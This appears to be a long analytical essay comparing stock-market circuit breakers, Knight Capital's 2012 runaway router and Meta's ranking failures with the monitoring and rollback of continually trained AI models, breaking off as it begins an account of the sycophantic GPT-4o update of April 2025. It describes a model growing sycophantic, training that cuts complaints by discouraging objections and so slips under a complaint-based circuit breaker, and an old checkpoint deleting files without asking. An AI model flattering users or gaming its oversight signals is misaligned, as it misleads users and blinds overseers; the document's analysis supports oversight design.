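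Market-wide halts cover this gap because they depend on how far the S&P 500 has fallen from a fixed point, its closing level the previous day. A fall of 7% stops all US share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15. Neither threshold applies after 3:25 p.m., but a fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010 the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which the market did not reach. The present 7% threshold would have halted trading that afternoon. Since the current thresholds took effect in 2013, the market has reached the 7% threshold on four days, all in March 2020.

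Price limits in overnight trading would also be measured from a fixed starting point. The New York Stock Exchange plans a session from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). NYSE Arca, one of the group's exchanges, is due to begin on Sunday 6 December 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Wall Street Prepares for 23-Hour Trading* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) contains the exchanges' proposal for temporary limits. The lower limit would be 20% below the closing price or the last sale before 7:45 p.m., whichever is lower, and the upper limit would be 20% above whichever is higher. Any share that closed at $1 or more would be allowed to move by at least $3, so one that closed at $10 could fall by 30%.

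The exchanges intend to collect data on overnight trading and then replace these fixed limits with bands closer to the daytime ones. They acknowledge that a fixed band can keep a price from reflecting real news. If orders keep arriving outside the band, the share's listing exchange can halt trading in the share for the rest of the session and leave the price to be settled in the morning, when there are more buyers and sellers.

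Futures exchanges also monitor how fast prices move. CME's Velocity Logic pauses trading in a contract if its price moves more than a set amount within a very short time. Stop Logic, the control triggered in 2010, deals with stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Before executing a chain of these orders, the exchange's software calculates whether they would move the price beyond a set range. If so, it pauses trading to give other buyers time to respond.

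European law also requires firms that run trading programs to monitor them. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, in force since January 2018, a firm's monitoring system must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, such as one of its programs setting off an exchange's circuit breaker. The firm must then act as soon as possible and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, a safeguard against failures such as Knight Capital's faulty software update in 2012. The five-second limit covers only the machine's part of detection latency, because someone still has to read the alert, believe it and decide what to do. Even five seconds is long compared with the pace of trading in May 2010, when high-frequency traders at the peak traded about 9,600 E-minis in that time.

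The regulation also requires firms to test a trading program before deployment and before any substantial update. For each material change, the firm must record the date, the nature of the change, who made it and who approved it. These duties suit software that engineers revise from time to time. When a program adjusts its own parameters from live trades, no engineer makes each change, and the regulation does not quantify how much self-adjustment counts as material. A firm using such a program could meet the five-second rule, which concerns the program's orders, without being able to say which version placed them.

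Some evidence suggests that the daytime price bands work. According to the exchanges' 2026 proposal in the SEC notice, studies by the exchanges and by the SEC's own economists during the pilot period found that the bands dampened volatility. The SEC made the plan permanent in 2019. But such studies mostly cover ordinary days, and the strongest objections to halts are based on what happens on days of panic.

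### When a halt makes things worse

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, the US market opened in disorder and the Dow dropped by more than 1,000 points within minutes. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 securities, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. The disruption was worst in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. A fund's price normally stays close to the value of its basket because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning, many of the underlying shares had not opened or were paused. The pauses were meant to calm trading in individual securities, but they also removed prices that dealers needed to value the funds, so dealers offered much lower prices or none. Some funds fell by over 30%, far more than the shares they held.

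The exchanges responded by changing how trading restarts. After a pause, other exchanges now wait for the stock's main exchange to reopen it through an auction, which collects buy and sell orders and sets one price that matches as many of them as possible. If the auction produces no price within the permitted range, the pause continues and the range widens. The exchanges also dropped a rule that had doubled the width of the bands during the first 15 minutes of the day. In 2025, those minutes still accounted for 17% of the pauses, by the LULD Plan Operating Committee's figures, but only 4% of regular trading time.

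China had a worse experience with trading halts. On 4 January 2016 its stock exchanges introduced a market-wide halt based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A 5% move stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. The index fell 5% that afternoon, and the fall reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January the index was down 5% about 12 minutes after the market opened, and down 7% roughly two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

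Economists call the suspected cause the magnet effect. Suppose an investor must sell shares today to repay a loan, the index is down 6%, and trading will halt if the fall reaches 7%. The investor sells now rather than wait for a better price and risk being unable to sell at all. Others do the same, and their sales trigger the halt they feared. Subrahmanyam, in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), showed that the prospect of a halt can make prices more volatile by leading traders to trade earlier. Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing reached a similar result in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, the existence of a halt rule lowers share prices and makes them more volatile, and the market becomes more likely to reach the threshold as it gets closer.

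The evidence for this theory is mixed. *The magnet effect of price limits* (Cho, Russell, Tiao and Tsay, 2003) found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where a share could move by at most 7% a day, accelerated towards the upper limit, but it found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower one. Fear of being trapped should matter most when prices are falling, so this only partly supports the theory. *On the magnet effect of price limits* (Abad and Pascual, 2007) found no magnet effect on the Spanish exchange, where a share that reaches its limit goes into a short auction. Sellers have less reason to hurry if they expect to trade again within minutes.

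The four US halts of March 2020 also went better than China's. Each followed a 7% fall in the S&P 500, trading resumed after 15 minutes, and the index never reached the 13% fall that would have triggered a second halt that day. A working group of exchanges and other market participants later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and helped to calm the market. Exchanges have a stake in that finding, and three of the four halts came within minutes of the opening bell, which left little time for anyone to rush to sell before trading stopped. Still, after trading resumed, the US index could fall another six percentage points before the next halt, while China's could fall only two more before trading stopped until the following day.

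The Chinese halt doesn't fully explain that week's losses. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the approaching end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Prices kept falling after the regulator dropped the rule, and the Shanghai Composite index lost 6.4% on 26 January. Still, the speed of the second fall on both days suggests that investors rushed to sell while they still could. A halt is probably riskier when people can see it coming, when it lasts a long time and when the next threshold is close.

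### Where the comparison with AI models fails

A share price is a single public number that an exchange records at every trade with very little effort. Software can detect when it moves 5% within five minutes without judging whether the move is good or bad. An AI model's behaviour has no equivalent number, so someone has to sample and grade its replies. Staff reviewing 500 replies a day would need about two days to notice that harm had doubled, whereas Stop Logic acted within a second of the E-mini's low.

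An operator can apply rules like those of an exchange to the few quantities that software measures directly, such as failed requests, response times, refusals or suggestions that users reject. An alert within five seconds is feasible when any of these suddenly worsens. Such an alert would not catch a model that has become slightly more flattering, or one that gives bad medical advice to a small group of users who seem satisfied with it.

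A price move also means the same thing to everyone who trades the stock, whereas an apparent change in a model may only reflect a change in what users ask. An exchange doesn't need to know whether a faulty program or bad news moved the price, because it pauses trading in either case. If an operator mistakes a change in users' questions for a change in the model and restores an earlier checkpoint, the model loses recent improvements and the apparent problem remains.

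Pauses also work differently for markets and models. During a five-second or five-minute halt, traders check their information and enter new orders, which repair the price. A faulty model does not improve during an update freeze. Taking it offline stops the harm, but the fault returns with the model unless someone has replaced the checkpoint. Rollback, however, is more complete for a model than for a market, because an exchange can cancel trades but can't restore the orders and expectations that traders held at 2:40 p.m.

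The exchanges could cancel trades in 2010 because every trade had a recorded time, a price and two identifiable parties, and because they could choose a numerical cut-off. A chatbot's operator may have logs of every conversation but no comparable test for which replies to withdraw. By the time the operator finds the faulty replies, a user may have taken the advice or built other software on top of the code in them, and restoring an earlier checkpoint would not undo this because it changes only future replies.

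The magnet effect should be weaker for AI services, because most users gain nothing by acting before a model is paused. A related problem could arise if a circuit breaker is triggered by the same user reactions that training penalizes, such as complaints or rejected suggestions. Each update will tend to reduce those reactions, either by improving the answers or by making users less likely to object. In the second case, the reactions fall further below the threshold while the harm grows. Share prices can also mislead a circuit breaker, but stock exchanges do not repeatedly adjust traders' behavior to keep prices within the band.

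## Knight Capital's faulty software update in 2012

The controls adopted after the flash crash work at the exchange, once a firm's orders have arrived. On 1 August 2012, a fault inside Knight Capital kept orders flowing for about 45 minutes while staff tried to stop them. Knight, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million. None of its software learned, but the case isolates response latency unusually well because people noticed the problem within minutes and still could not stop it quickly.

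The fullest account is the SEC's 2013 order settling its charges against Knight, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How the old code came back

Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a trading program for retail investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code for SMARS so its customers could take part. The new code was supposed to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted.

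The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. A "yes" had once switched on Power Peg, but now it would mark an order for the retail program. The flag's effect therefore depended on which code a server was running.

Power Peg originally relied on a counter that added up the shares traded for a customer's order and stopped the router once the order was complete. In 2005, after retiring Power Peg, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After this change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order was filled.

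Knight began installing the new code in stages on SMARS's eight servers on 27 July. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The staged release gave no protection because the new code worked and the danger came from the server that hadn't received it.

On 1 August, customers' orders arrived with the flag set to "yes". Seven servers handled them correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg. By the time the orders stopped, Power Peg had turned 212 of them into more than 4 million trades, or nearly 19,000 per order. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it did not own the shares and would have to buy them back.

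Wagner (2012), in *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*, puts the final trading loss at $461.1 million. That averages about $10.2 million a minute over 45 minutes, though much of the loss came later. According to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012), Knight's trades pushed up the price of many stocks, and the firm appears to have lost money when it sold the overvalued shares back for less. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by over 10%. Every extra minute therefore added to Knight's unwanted holdings and could worsen the prices at which it would have to unwind them.

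### From the first warning to the last order

Some orders for the new program were meant for trading before the market opened. When the SMARS router began processing them at 8:01 a.m. New York time, an internal system started sending staff emails that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. Nobody used them later to find the fault. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had included the emails in its monitoring.

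John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, objects to this kind of reasoning in Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013). He argues that a regulator's order lists what people failed to do without explaining why their actions made sense to them at the time. The emails look damning in hindsight, but the SEC did not establish whether staff had seen such messages before or had any reason to trust them.

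This is a fair defence of the people who received the emails, but a weaker defence of how Knight had set up those emails. Knight had not used Power Peg for nine years, so errors that mentioned it were probably rare. An automatic phone call to an engineer whenever one appeared would then have raised few false alarms. But someone would have had to think of that rule in advance, when the old code seemed harmless.

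When the market opened at 9:30, senior staff saw a large position building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily kept trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. Knight had set a $2 million limit on this account, but its main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, didn't display it. PMON also sent no automatic alerts, lagged when trading was heavy and could not stop orders. Because the account held trades from several sources, staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

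Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced report in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown* that trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third. Exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012). Unnamed sources cited in IEEE Spectrum's *New insights into Knight Capital trading snafu* said that Knight's staff looked through eight sets of software before they found the fault. Volume peaked at 9:58 and was nearly back to normal by 10:15.

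Accounts differ on who stopped the orders. The SEC describes Knight as stopping them, while the Wall Street Journal's sources said the exchange called several times and then decided to shut the firm off.

If we take the 9:35 call as the moment of recognition, detection took five minutes and response took 40. At the average rate of loss, Knight lost about $51 million during detection and $410 million during the response. Disconnecting the router within a minute of the call would have saved about $400 million. The volume figures suggest that the faulty trading was lightest at the start, so an even larger share of the loss probably came during the response. Faster detection after 9:30 could have saved relatively little, but acting on the emails before 9:30 could have prevented the entire loss.

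### Why removing the new code made things worse

Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, including when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Its technology team looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. During this time, the team uninstalled the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Orders with the flag then triggered Power Peg on those servers as well.

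Allspaw's Kitchen Soap essay treats the rollback as unsurprising, since engineers who see a problem just after a release often go back to the last version that worked. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, a second- or third-hand account based partly on insiders, likewise says that engineers had traced the fault to SMARS and hoped to keep trading on a version they trusted. It adds that losses accelerated after the rollback. Its details should be treated with caution, because it mentions ten servers and the SEC counted eight. The SEC confirms that the rollback worsened the problem but doesn't say when it happened, so its cost can't be separated from the rest of the loss.

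The earlier version had worked in July because customers' orders did not yet use the flag for the retail program. After Knight removed the new code, orders kept arriving with the flag set to "yes". The fault occurred when the old code processed these orders, so the rollback spread it from one server to all eight. To return to the July state, Knight would also have had to stop accepting orders for the retail program. Alternatively, it could have installed the new code on the eighth server.

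A rollback can worsen a fault in this way whenever something around the restored version has changed since it was last used. Suppose a coding assistant has a "clean" command that only lists unneeded files, and its developers later change the command to delete them. They train newer checkpoints to ask the user before running it. If they then restore an older checkpoint because of an unrelated fault, it may run the command without asking, as it did when the command was harmless. Testing the old checkpoint with the current tools would reveal the problem.

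Staff who don't yet know the cause can also roll back one server and watch it before changing the others. At Knight, rolling back a healthy server would have made it flood the market with orders, showing staff that the old code was to blame. Waiting a minute for that result would have cost about $10 million at the average rate of loss. Disconnecting SMARS first would have avoided this cost and given staff time to search for the cause, although customers' orders would have gone unfilled. Knight lost some of that business anyway when three retail brokers temporarily stopped sending it orders, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012).

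Even a correct rollback would have left Knight with the shares. The New York Stock Exchange identified irregular trading in 148 stocks but undid trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the unwanted holdings at a discount.

### What an automatic limit would have changed

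Knight could have connected the 33 Account's $2 million limit to SMARS so that the router stopped sending orders once the account exceeded it. Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales totaled $6.65 billion, or about $148 million a minute. At that average rate, the account would have reached its limit in less than a second. The table assumes that the position grew steadily and that Knight would have lost about 7% of it no matter when trading stopped.

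| When the orders stop | Unwanted position | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit, after 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| After 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| At a $100 million limit, after 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| At 9:36, a minute after the exchange's call | $890 million | $61 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $461 million |

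An early stop would probably have cost less than these estimates, because the faulty trading started slowly and a smaller position would have moved prices less. The exact threshold matters little, since even a limit 50 times as high would have prevented more than 98% of the loss. Software would have stopped the trading at that limit without anyone first having to find the cause.

The limit would have needed better data than PMON supplied, since PMON recorded trades only after they had happened and fell behind during busy periods. It would also have had to count orders that SMARS had sent but exchanges had not yet filled, because otherwise SMARS could have sent a burst of orders before the first trades showed up in the account. Knight's existing position limits for some of its trading groups did not count unfilled orders.

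Knight could also have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. A router should never trade more shares than the customer ordered, so this check needs no estimate of normal activity. Another part of Knight's system had detected that the customers' orders were complete, but it did not pass this information to SMARS.

Allspaw's warning about hindsight applies less to these limits than to the emails. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, already required brokers to block orders that would exceed preset capital thresholds. One part of Knight also had the necessary technology, software that automatically stopped certain trading strategies when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market. It fixed that system but did not broadly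 review whether its other systems could send faulty orders. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the 2012 losses, the first case under the market access rule.

Firms leave out such checks partly to gain speed. The Chicago Fed's researchers interviewed more than 30 market participants and technology suppliers, and found that most trading firms with their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies so that orders would reach the exchange sooner. Two-thirds of the firms that traded with their own money had experienced at least one runaway program. At one firm, an engineer fixing the error that caused a first incident introduced the bug that caused a second. The researchers suggested that position limits, loss limits, a kill switch and a cap on the number of orders sent in a given time might have contained Knight's loss.

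Automatic limits can also stop a system that is working properly. The SEC did not report how often the 33 Account passed $2 million on ordinary days. If this happened every week, a hard stop at that level would have repeatedly cut one of the country's largest brokers off from the market, and staff would have had good reason to raise the limit or disable it. At an SEC meeting in October 2012, summarised in SIFMA's *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, the agency's chair, Mary Schapiro, asked whether a blunt but simple kill switch would be best. The industry panelists preferred several layers of thresholds, with time for a firm to explain itself before the switch took effect. At its average rate of loss, Knight would have lost about $31 million during a three-minute explanation.

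A stop is also of little use if staff can lift it without understanding what triggered it. The SEC (2015) found that on 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders to exchanges in less than an hour. Unlike Knight's router, Goldman's system had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing messages when their rate became too high. The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reports that an employee lifted several of them by hand because he believed he had the authority and nobody objected. Exchanges executed about 1.5 million options contracts within minutes of the market opening. According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Goldman Sachs Neither Admits Nor Denies, to Pay $7 Million*, the SEC alleged that Goldman had not properly communicated its policy on lifting the blocks. Requiring a second person to confirm the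 cause before anyone lifted a block might have kept those orders from going out, but it would also have prolonged the interruption after a false alarm.

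## Ranking failures at Facebook and Instagram

Recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees, have learned from live use for years. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has had three well-documented ranking failures. In 2018 it adopted a formula that rewarded angry posts, and it took more than two and a half years to stop counting anger in a post's favour. A software bug weakened Facebook's controls on misinformation from October 2021 until March 2022. In February 2025, an error that Meta did not explain filled some Instagram feeds with violent videos for about a day. Nothing published suggests that continual learning caused any of these failures, but they show how much damage can remain after an error is corrected.

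### How recommenders learn from live use

A recommender estimates how likely a user is to click, like or watch each item, and ranks the items accordingly. It represents users and items by embeddings, lists of numbers that it adjusts as people respond. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Monolith*, describe how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, keeps these numbers current through online training, a form of continual learning that uses new data as they arrive:

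1. Software records what a user was shown and what the user did.
2. A second program matches the two records to make a training example.
3. A training server uses the example to adjust its copy of the model.
4. About once a minute, the training server sends the embeddings that have changed to the live servers, which answer users' requests.

ByteDance's model takes up several terabytes, so copying all of it would be slow. If 100,000 embeddings change in a minute, sending only those takes about 400 megabytes. ByteDance copies the weights shared by all users and items just once a day, because they change more slowly. A live model combines embeddings that are a minute old with shared weights that may be a day old. This makes an evaluation gate hard to apply, because the combination changes every minute and is never tested as a single checkpoint.

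Instagram now updates even faster. On Reels, its short-video feed, an early-stage model scores about a thousand candidate videos for each request. Na, Yin and colleagues (2026) report in *Memory Layer* that a video's new embedding reaches the live servers in about 20 seconds. Before the system changed in late 2025, this took about five minutes. The training system sends a batch every 15 seconds, or 5,760 a day. In a test, views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and the share of new videos that reached 10,000 views within three days rose by 5–6%. Harmful videos that Instagram's filters miss presumably also get more views soon after they are posted.

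Companies update this often because recommenders make worse predictions when updates stop. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of advertising data and tested it on the next two. They measured the probability that it would rank an advertisement someone had clicked above one that nobody had. This was about 79.4% without further updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, and 79.80% with updates every 30 minutes. On one of ByteDance's live advertising models, however, online training improved the same measure by 14–18% over training in batches. The effect of a freeze on predictions evidently varies a great deal between products.

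*Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Accuracy fell quickly when updates stopped and recovered sharply when they resumed. The paper proposes training the model on the live servers, which would cut the update delay to less than a second. An operator would then have no time to test an update between training and use.

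### A bug that took months to find

Facebook deletes posts that clearly break its rules and demotes many others, ranking them lower so that fewer people see them. The Jakarta Post's *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* (2022) explains that the demoted posts include those fact-checkers have rated false. In October 2021, Facebook engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022) gives the fullest account, drawing on a leaked internal report.

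Posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged were getting up to 30% more views worldwide, when the system should have been suppressing them. The system also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause at first. The surge faded after a few weeks, then returned several times until they fixed the problem on 11 March 2022. They traced it to a software bug introduced in 2019.

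The internal report called this a "massive ranking failure" that had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Meta spokesperson Joe Osborne told The Verge that the company detected inconsistencies on five occasions, which coincided with "small, temporary increases to internal metrics". Meta added, in a statement quoted in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), that the bug affected very few views because most posts are not eligible for demotion.

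These descriptions may be compatible. If flagged accounts normally received 1% of all views, a 30% rise would add only 0.3 percentage points, even if the faulty software had ranked half of everything people saw. But nobody outside Meta knows what share of views was affected, so outsiders can't calculate exposure. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it’s too big to manage*, noted that Osborne gave no data for his claim. Outsiders had few ways to check it, since Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, to new users. Even a visible rise in violent content could have come from the war in Ukraine.

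How quickly Facebook detected the problem depends on when the harm began. According to the internal documents, the bug had no noticeable effect until October 2021. If it was harmless until then, engineers noticed it within weeks at most, and nearly all of the delay was response latency, which lasted 131 to 161 days depending on the date in October. A recommender that copies new embeddings every minute would make about 200,000 updates in that time. If the bug had been promoting a few bad posts since 2019 without anyone noticing, detection alone took around two years or longer.

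The bug was probably harder to find because it was about two years old, and engineers who see a sudden problem tend to suspect a recent change. Something else must have triggered it in October, much as a reused flag triggered Knight's Power Peg, but Meta did not say what. Rolling back to the September 2021 software would not have removed the bug, but it might still have helped if the trigger was other software. It would not have helped if the trigger was a change in what people posted.

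The surges also came and went, which makes repairs difficult to judge. If surges arrive at random, about once a month, there is a 37% chance of a month without one even after a repair that does nothing. Engineers would have to wait three months for the chance of seeing no surges after a failed repair to fall to 5%. They can save time by reproducing the fault in a test system, but only once they know what triggers it.

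Facebook could have limited the harm without finding the bug. It knew which accounts fact-checkers had flagged and could count views of their posts. A circuit breaker could have kept those accounts out of other people's feeds whenever their views rose sharply, though it would also have hidden some harmless posts. The circuit breaker would have had to work separately from the demotion software, which had failed.

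Demotion had already failed in another way. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that a Facebook data scientist found in 2019 that ranking scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but some scored as high as a billion. Facebook demoted some posts by halving their scores, so a post that scored a billion could be demoted and still appear at the top of the feed.

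A permanent comparison group could reveal both faults. Facebook once turned off safety measures for some users to test whether they worked, and those users saw more misinformation. If a company always kept a small group like this, a shrinking difference between the group's feeds and everyone else's would be a sign that demotion had stopped working. However, the people in the group would see more harmful posts for as long as the comparison lasted.

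### The formula that rewarded anger

Facebook's 2018 ranking change did harm even though the software worked as designed. People commented, liked and reshared less during 2017. On 11 January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that product teams would shift their focus from relevant content to helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018).

Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* gives the scoring formula from an internal note. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a comment with at least five different words 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a measure of how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A five-word insult from a stranger could earn 9 points, and 12 such insults would score more than 100 likes at full value.

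Staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries, and the company tested three strengths of the formula on a subset of users before launch. Such a test can measure how users respond to a new ranking, but it will probably miss how publishers respond. A newspaper or political party has little reason to change what it posts while the new ranking applies to only a small part of its audience.

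Publishers changed their behavior after the launch. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Jonah Peretti, then BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained that the most divisive posts were spreading furthest and that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. One Polish party estimated that the new formula had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative. The table combines dates from Hagey and Horwitz, Metz, and Merrill and Oremus.

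| Date | What Facebook learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Daily use on Android phones in India was suffering | Gave video more weight, in 11 countries by the end of September |
| Summer 2018 | Many surveyed users thought their feeds had got worse | Cut all emoji reactions from 5 points to 4 at some time that year |
| November 2018 | Posts with negative comments got more clicks | No recorded change |
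| April 2019 | European parties were posting more negative material | Introduced a demotion for posts with unusually many angry reactions |
| Second half of 2019 | Angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts | Rejected a worldwide cut in their weight |
| Spring 2020 | In tests, false content fell when likely reshares counted for less | Made that change mainly for civic and health posts |
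| September 2020 | Users disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts | Cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero |

Some of the evidence against the formula is weak. BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so Peretti had a commercial reason to object. In Spain, insults and threats on political Facebook pages rose 43% over 15 months, but that period began in late 2017, before the formula launched and during the conflict over Catalan independence.

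The cause of a gradual change in the tone of politics is also hard to identify. Facebook argued that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed. Outside researchers studying local US parties' posts found a shift in late 2018 that favoured Republican groups, but according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, they could not establish why without access to the algorithm.

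The correction provides better evidence. When Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. Users were just as active as before, so this change, at least, did not cause the loss of engagement that managers had worried about.

Facebook had reacted faster when the formula hurt its user numbers. It noticed the problem in India within about three months and had adjusted the ranking in 11 countries by the end of September 2018. Researchers had linked negative comments to clicks by November 2018, but the angry reaction kept a positive weight for another 22 months. Facebook spent little of that time on technical investigation. Managers hesitated to value some emotions above others, and Zuckerberg resisted extending the 2020 change to reshares if it reduced engagement. A circuit breaker based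 on engagement would not have helped, because the formula was raising engagement, as intended.

### Violent videos on Reels

On Wednesday 26 February 2025, Instagram users around the world reported feeds full of people being beaten, shot and killed. One user quoted in 404 Media's *Instagram 'Error' Turned Reels Into Neverending Scroll of Murder, Gore, and Violence* counted around 70 murders that day. Meta told Business Insider the same day that it had fixed the error, according to The Express Tribune's *Meta Apologizes for Surge of Graphic Content on Instagram Reels* (2025). CBS News received an apology from Meta on Thursday, according to its article *Meta apologizes for error that exposed some Instagram users to violent content*.

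The start is less certain. Duffy (2025), in *Meta apologizes, fixes glitch that caused violent video recommendations on Reels*, mentions reports from both Tuesday and Wednesday, and 404 Media said only that the problem began in the previous few days. The episode therefore probably lasted between one and three days, and the published dates don't separate detection time from response time. Meta said the error was unrelated to its January decision to loosen content moderation, but it did not give the cause or, according to NDTV, the number of people affected.

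Anyone who opened the app and saw several killings in a row knew without statistics that something was wrong, and no manager was likely to defend the result as good for engagement. Software could also have detected the fault. Instagram had already marked many of the videos as "sensitive content", so it could have counted how often it recommended marked videos and paused those recommendations when the count jumped. That would have stopped many of the violent recommendations without waiting for complaints, though it would have missed violent videos that Instagram had failed to mark.

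### What a rollback could restore

Some effects of a faulty ranking remain after it is corrected. Matthew Furman, a student who runs more than 40 Instagram pages of graphic violence, told CBS News that posts several months old suddenly went viral on 26 February. He estimated that his pages gained about 200,000 followers that day. Restoring the earlier recommender would not remove those followers, who could continue to receive his new posts. Operators of such pages can sell one with about 100,000 followers for $1,000 to $3,000, so the followers he gained that day may be worth several thousand dollars.

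Instagram could in principle cancel every follow made during the error, but some people followed those pages because they wanted to. CBS News also found violent videos on Reels in the months after the error. The error can't have caused all of them, because users described seeing similar videos before it.

Even choosing a version to restore in place of the 2018 formula would have been difficult. Emoji reactions had counted as five likes since 2017, so returning to the December 2017 ranking would have kept the extra weight on angry reactions. It would also have brought back the ranking under which people were commenting less. Facebook did better to change individual weights and keep the rest of the formula.

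Publishers and parties would still have needed time to readjust. By 2019, some European parties had told Facebook that they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform, and Spanish parties said they felt trapped in a cycle of negative campaigning. A party that goes back to positive posts may lose attention to rivals that don't. The improvement Facebook measured in 2020 was in what users saw, so it doesn't show whether parties and publishers changed what they produced.

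A ranking fault can also distort the data that a system keeps learning from. During Facebook's 2021–22 failure, people clicked and commented on posts that the system should have demoted. It is unclear whether Facebook's models learned from those reactions. If a recommender did learn from such reactions, its operator could restore a checkpoint from before the fault, but the model would relearn the same things if it then trained on the same log. Deleting reactions to the wrongly promoted posts would not fully correct the log, because those posts displaced others, which got fewer views and clicks as a result.

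Restoring a whole recommender to an earlier state also loses more learning than the routine recovery of a failed server. ByteDance saves the state of its training servers only once a day. Liu and colleagues justify this with an example of 1,000 servers, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day. One fails about every ten days, and if the service has 15 million daily users, the model loses a day's learning about 15,000 of them. Rolling back the whole model by one day would lose that day's learning about all 15 million. Rolling it back by five months would also leave it with no embeddings for people who had joined or anything posted in that time.

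In Instagram's older system, only 10–20% of videos less than 15 minutes old had an embedding on the live servers, and Na and colleagues report that the ranking model gave the others a fixed low score. Each hour, Instagram also deployed a full snapshot that replaced recent embeddings with versions based on data several hours old. This was in effect a small accidental rollback, and the company measured a drop in the freshness of recommendations each time. The newer system can score a video without an embedding by using general information such as who posted it, which should make a rollback less disruptive.

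An operator can recover some of the lost learning by retraining. ByteDance's system stores its training examples as well as sending them straight to the model, so engineers could restore an old checkpoint and train it on the stored examples from before and after the fault. They would first have to know when the fault began, which for Facebook's bug could be 2019, when the faulty code went in, or October 2021, when engineers noticed the first surge.

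## The GPT-4o update withdrawn in April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released it because test users liked it, although some of the company's expert testers thought something was off. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them when it should have objected. OpenAI recognised the fault after about three days and took about two more days to restore an earlier version.

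Training on users' reactions helped cause the problem with this GPT-4o update, whereas Knight's losses had nothing to do with learning and Facebook's ranking failures had no known connection with it. The update still wasn't an example of continual learning, because OpenAI finished training it before release. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, while Cursor retrains its coding models on live use every few hours.

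### From rollout to rollback

The dates below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May.

| Day | What OpenAI did |
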